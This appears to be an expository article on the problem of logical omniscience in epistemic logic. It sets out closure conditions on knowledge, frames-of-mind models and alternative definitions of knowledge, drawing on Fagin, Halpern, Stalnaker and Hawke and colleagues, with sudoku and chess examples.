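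Suppose a designer programs processor A to send B a signal only after A has saved a file. In every global state where B has received the signal, the file has been saved, so B knows that the file has been saved. This holds even if B is a simple circuit that switches on a light when the signal arrives. In *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires. They call this notion of knowledge external because the designer ascribes it to the parts of the system. The parts don't compute what they know and need not be able to answer questions about it.

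Logical omniscience is then what the designer wants. If "the file has been saved" implies "a backup exists", then a backup exists in every global state where B has received the signal, and the designer can rely on this. This notion of knowledge is close to the reading of K_a p that Hintikka mentioned but did not favour, "it follows from what a knows that p". The drawback of that reading was that it left no symbol for what a person actually knows, but a designer who only wants to prove that a system works does not need one.

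The defence fails when an agent has to act on what it knows. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of an adversary in computer security who cannot factor a large number. Some codes are safe only while nobody can factor a certain published number. But a given number has the same factors in every possible world, so the truth clause implies that anyone who has read the number knows its factors and can already break the code.

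Fagin and colleagues use chess as their example for people. A person can know the rules without knowing whether White has a winning strategy, a plan that wins against every possible reply. But the rules settle the question, so by the truth clause everyone who knows them knows the answer. Lack of computing power is an obvious explanation for the person's ignorance, but Fagin and colleagues stress that there are others. People reason badly, and they sometimes refuse to acknowledge a consequence that they could easily have worked out.

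Limited computing power does not always prevent omniscience either. Fagin and colleagues imagine that Alice has narrowed the possibilities down to three worlds. To find out whether she knows a formula, she only has to check it at those three, even if its full truth table has 2^300 rows. Every valid formula passes the check, so Alice may well know them all. But she can't tell which of the formulas that pass are valid and which are merely true at her three worlds. The sudoku solver is worse off because she has no list of the worlds that remain open, only the rules and the printed digits. She would have to solve the puzzle to produce the list.

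### Seven conditions

Chapter 9 of the book treats logical omniscience as a family of conditions on what an agent knows:

| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full logical omniscience | If the agent knows every formula in a set, and q is a logical consequence of the set, the agent knows q. |
| Knowledge of valid formulas | If q is valid, the agent knows q. |
| Closure under logical implication | If the agent knows p, and q is a logical consequence of p, the agent knows q. |
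| Closure under logical equivalence | If the agent knows p, and p and q are logical consequences of each other, the agent knows q. |
| Closure under valid implication | If the agent knows p, and "if p then q" is valid, the agent knows q. |
| Closure under known implication | If the agent knows p and knows "if p then q", the agent knows q. |
| Closure under conjunction | If the agent knows p and knows q, the agent knows "p and q". |

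(The book's own name for closure under known implication is "closure under material implication".)

Full logical omniscience is relative to a class of models, because logical consequence is. Suppose Ann knows that Bob knows p. In the class of all models, a world need not be accessible from itself, so p does not follow from "Bob knows p", and Ann can be fully omniscient without knowing p. In the class of models where every world is accessible from itself, p does follow, so a fully omniscient Ann must know p.

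Closure under known implication and closure under valid implication place different requirements on a knower. Let p state the rules of sudoku and the printed digits of a puzzle, and let q state the correct digit for the top left corner. Suppose a solver knows p but has not worked out that q follows. Because "if p then q" is valid, closure under valid implication requires her to know q already. Closure under known implication requires this only if she also knows that q follows from p. She is therefore not a counterexample to closure under known implication, whereas Hocutt's obtuse man is, because he knew the conditional and still failed to draw the conclusion.

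### Which forms follow from which

When "and" and "if ... then" have their usual meanings, full logical omniscience implies all the other forms. Four are special cases, each with a different set of premises: the empty set for knowledge of valid formulas, p alone for closure under logical implication, p with "if p then q" for closure under known implication, and p with q for closure under conjunction. Closure under logical implication implies closure under logical equivalence, and it is the same as closure under valid implication because q follows from p exactly when "if p then q" is valid.

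Two of the forms are much stronger together than apart. In an exercise, Fagin and colleagues ask the reader to show that closure under known implication and knowledge of valid formulas jointly imply closure under logical implication. For the sudoku solver the argument is this:

1. She knows p (supposition).
2. "If p then q" is valid, because q follows from p.
3. She knows "if p then q" (from line 2, by knowledge of valid formulas).
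4. She knows q (from lines 1 and 3, by closure under known implication).

Closure under conjunction follows similarly. "If p, then if q then p and q" is valid, so the agent knows it. If she also knows p and knows q, then she knows "p and q" by two uses of closure under known implication. Repeating such steps shows that she knows whatever follows from any finite number of things she knows.

Neither form has this effect alone. An agent who knows nothing trivially satisfies closure under known implication and every other form in the table that begins "If the agent knows p", but does not know the valid formulas.

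The same exercise breaks closure under logical implication into two simpler principles. The first is closure under logical equivalence. The second is that an agent who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. (Jago calls the second principle "closure under conjunction", a name the book gives to its converse.) If q follows from p, then p is equivalent to "p and q". So an agent who knows p also knows "p and q", by the first principle, and therefore knows q, by the second. Both principles seem harmless, but together they imply that the sudoku solver knows the digit.

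### Frames of mind

Closure under logical implication and knowledge of valid formulas do not together entail closure under known implication. The book shows this with a model from earlier work by Fagin and Halpern.

The idea is that people do not always think with everything they know. Fagin and colleagues mention physicists who use both quantum theory and general relativity while believing the two may well be incompatible. In the model, each agent has one or more frames of mind, and each frame is the set of worlds the agent considers possible when thinking in that way. The agent knows p if p is true in every world of at least one frame.

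A small example has two worlds. At world u, p is true and q is false. At world v, both are false. The agent has two frames of mind, one containing only u and the other only v.

- The agent knows p, because p is true throughout the frame containing u.
- The agent knows "if p then q", because it is true throughout the frame containing v, where p is false.
- The agent does not know q, because q is false at both worlds.

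So closure under known implication fails. Closure under conjunction also fails, because no frame makes p and "if p then q" true together. But closure under logical implication holds in every model of this kind, because if p is true throughout some frame and q is true wherever p is, then q is true throughout the same frame. Knowledge of valid formulas also holds, because a valid formula is true throughout every frame.

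Closure under known implication can fail even when everything an agent knows is true, as Zoe's four worlds show. This answers a possible objection to the previous example, that the agent also knows "not p", through the frame containing v, and nobody can know both p and its negation. Let p again be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard", and suppose Zoe never connects the clucking with the neighbour's remark. One of her frames contains the worlds where there is a hen, w1 and w2. The other contains the worlds where "if p then q" is true, w1, w3 and w4. The actual world, w1, is in both frames, so everything she knows is true. She knows p and "if p then q", but q is false at w2 in one frame and at w4 in the other, so she does not know that there is a dog.

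Jago gives his own list of the forms and remarks that knowledge of valid formulas and closure under valid implication together entail closure under known implication. Both frames-of-mind examples are counterexamples. Closure under valid implication applies to one premise at a time, but known implication has two, p and "if p then q", so the agent must first combine them. Adding closure under conjunction would make the claim true, because the agent would then know their conjunction, which implies q.

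### Changing the definition of knowledge

*Reasoning About Knowledge* examines several changes to the definition of knowledge, including frames of mind. The table compares their general forms, without the optional extra conditions for each.

| Change | The agent knows p when | Forms that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences | the sentence p is on a list the agent has stored. | None |
| Sets of propositions | the set of worlds where p is true is on the agent's list. | Closure under logical equivalence |
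| Nonstandard logic | p is true at every accessible world, but p and "not p" may both be true at a world, or neither. | All except closure under known implication, with "follows" and "valid" judged by the weaker logic |
| Impossible worlds | p is true at every accessible world, including some that break the laws of logic. | None |
| Awareness | p is true at every accessible world and the agent is aware of p. | None |
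| Frames of mind | p is true throughout at least one frame of mind. | Knowledge of valid formulas; closure under logical implication, valid implication and logical equivalence |

The logicians Richard Montague and Dana Scott introduced the models that represent an agent's knowledge as a set of propositions. A proposition in these models is a set of worlds, so equivalent sentences express the same proposition and the agent cannot know one without the other. Without closure under conjunction, it is fairly easy to work out what the agent could fail to know. The agent can know thirty given sentences without knowing q as long as q is not equivalent to any of them. With closure under conjunction, one must also compare q with every conjunction of sentences from the thirty, and there are more than a billion of these.

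Closure under known implication fails in two rows, for different reasons. An agent with several frames of mind may hold the two premises in different frames and never combine them. In the nonstandard logic the agent does combine them, since closure under conjunction holds, but the conditional no longer supports the inference. "If p then q" is short for "not-p or q", so at a world where p and "not p" are both true, p and the conditional can be true without q. Agents in this logic still know every valid formula, but only trivially, since no formula of the original language is valid, as Fagin and colleagues show. Even "p or not p" fails at worlds where neither p nor "not p" is true.

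Awareness can mean, for example, having the relevant concepts or being able to work out in a given time whether a sentence is true. Some conditions on awareness bring back forms of omniscience. If anyone who is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts, then someone who knows p and knows "if p then q" is aware of q. Since q is also true at every accessible world, that person knows q, so knowledge is again closed under known implication.

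The result "None" in the table is easy to achieve, so it is not necessarily the best one. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, for any finite list of sentences, each of the three approaches marked "None" has a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. In the awareness model that they use, the agent has no accessible worlds. Every sentence therefore counts as true at all of them, and what the agent knows depends only on the list of sentences it is aware of. If at least one accessible world must obey the laws of logic, the sentences the agent knows must at least be consistent with each other. A list can record that the solver does not know the digit, but it cannot explain why, and Fagin and colleagues admit that lists of sentences or propositions arguably provide "ways of representing knowledge rather than modeling knowledge".

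### Disagreement about what the problem is

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) why anyone would want a theory of logically omniscient agents. One motive for idealising is to simplify, as when a physicist ignores friction to study the other forces on a moving body. Another is normative, since the ideal shows what good reasoning would achieve. But Stalnaker pointed out that a logically omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning, because it has nothing left to deduce. The idealisation therefore distorts every case in which someone reasons.

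This helps to explain why the same result is a problem for chess players but not for processors. The designer of a distributed system is not trying to describe any reasoning by its processors, so the idealisation leaves out nothing of interest. A theory of what people know has to describe their reasoning, which the assumption of omniscience leaves out.

In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) ask which closure principles hold for every knower because of what knowledge is, setting aside ideal agents and computing power. They think some do. For example, nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late, since the second fact is part of the first. For the same reason, they accept that anyone who knows a conjunction knows each conjunct. If they are right, the approaches marked "None" remove closure principles that should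 be kept.

They reject closure under logical implication, so they also have to reject closure under logical equivalence. Their explanation is that what a sentence says depends on its topic as well as on the worlds where it is true. In an example they borrow from Stalnaker, William III might have known that England could avoid war with France. This implies that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William could not have known that, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. "England could avoid war" is equivalent to "England could avoid war and could avoid nuclear war", but he could have known only the first.

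Hawke and colleagues reject closure under known implication for a different reason: people's knowledge is divided among frames of mind. In their example, Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York, that Fred's is in Boston, and which of the two cities is further north, but he may still not realise that travelling from Mary's home to Fred's would mean going north. They add that frames of mind alone would not remove knowledge of valid formulas or closure under logical implication, so their account also needs topics.

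Even putting the premises together may not produce knowledge of the conclusion. In another of their examples, Mary has checked her tax return carefully and knows that it contains no mistakes. She also knows that if it contains no mistakes, her accountant's report of one is wrong. But the accountant is very reliable, and this error is a rare one. When Mary considers these facts together, she reasonably begins to doubt her own checking. She loses her knowledge of the premise and does not gain knowledge of the conclusion. The case counts against the idea that logical omniscience at least describes what people would know if they followed the consequences of their knowledge far enough.

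The account has trouble with the sudoku solver, however. Under Hawke and colleagues' formal definition, someone knows q in a frame of mind if q is true at every world in that frame and the frame's topic includes the topic of q. The rules of sudoku are already about which digit goes in each square, including the top left one. So if the solver knows the rules and the printed digits in a single frame of mind, the definition implies that she knows the answer. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that a person can fully grasp a topic without knowing every consequence of what they know about it. For example, someone may know that there are 113 guests at a ball and understand what a prime number is without knowing that the number of guests is prime. Hawke and colleagues could reply that the solver holds different rules in different frames of mind. That explanation is natural for Jones,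 who may never have thought about Mary and Fred together, but less so for the solver, who has the whole puzzle in front of her and is thinking about nothing else.
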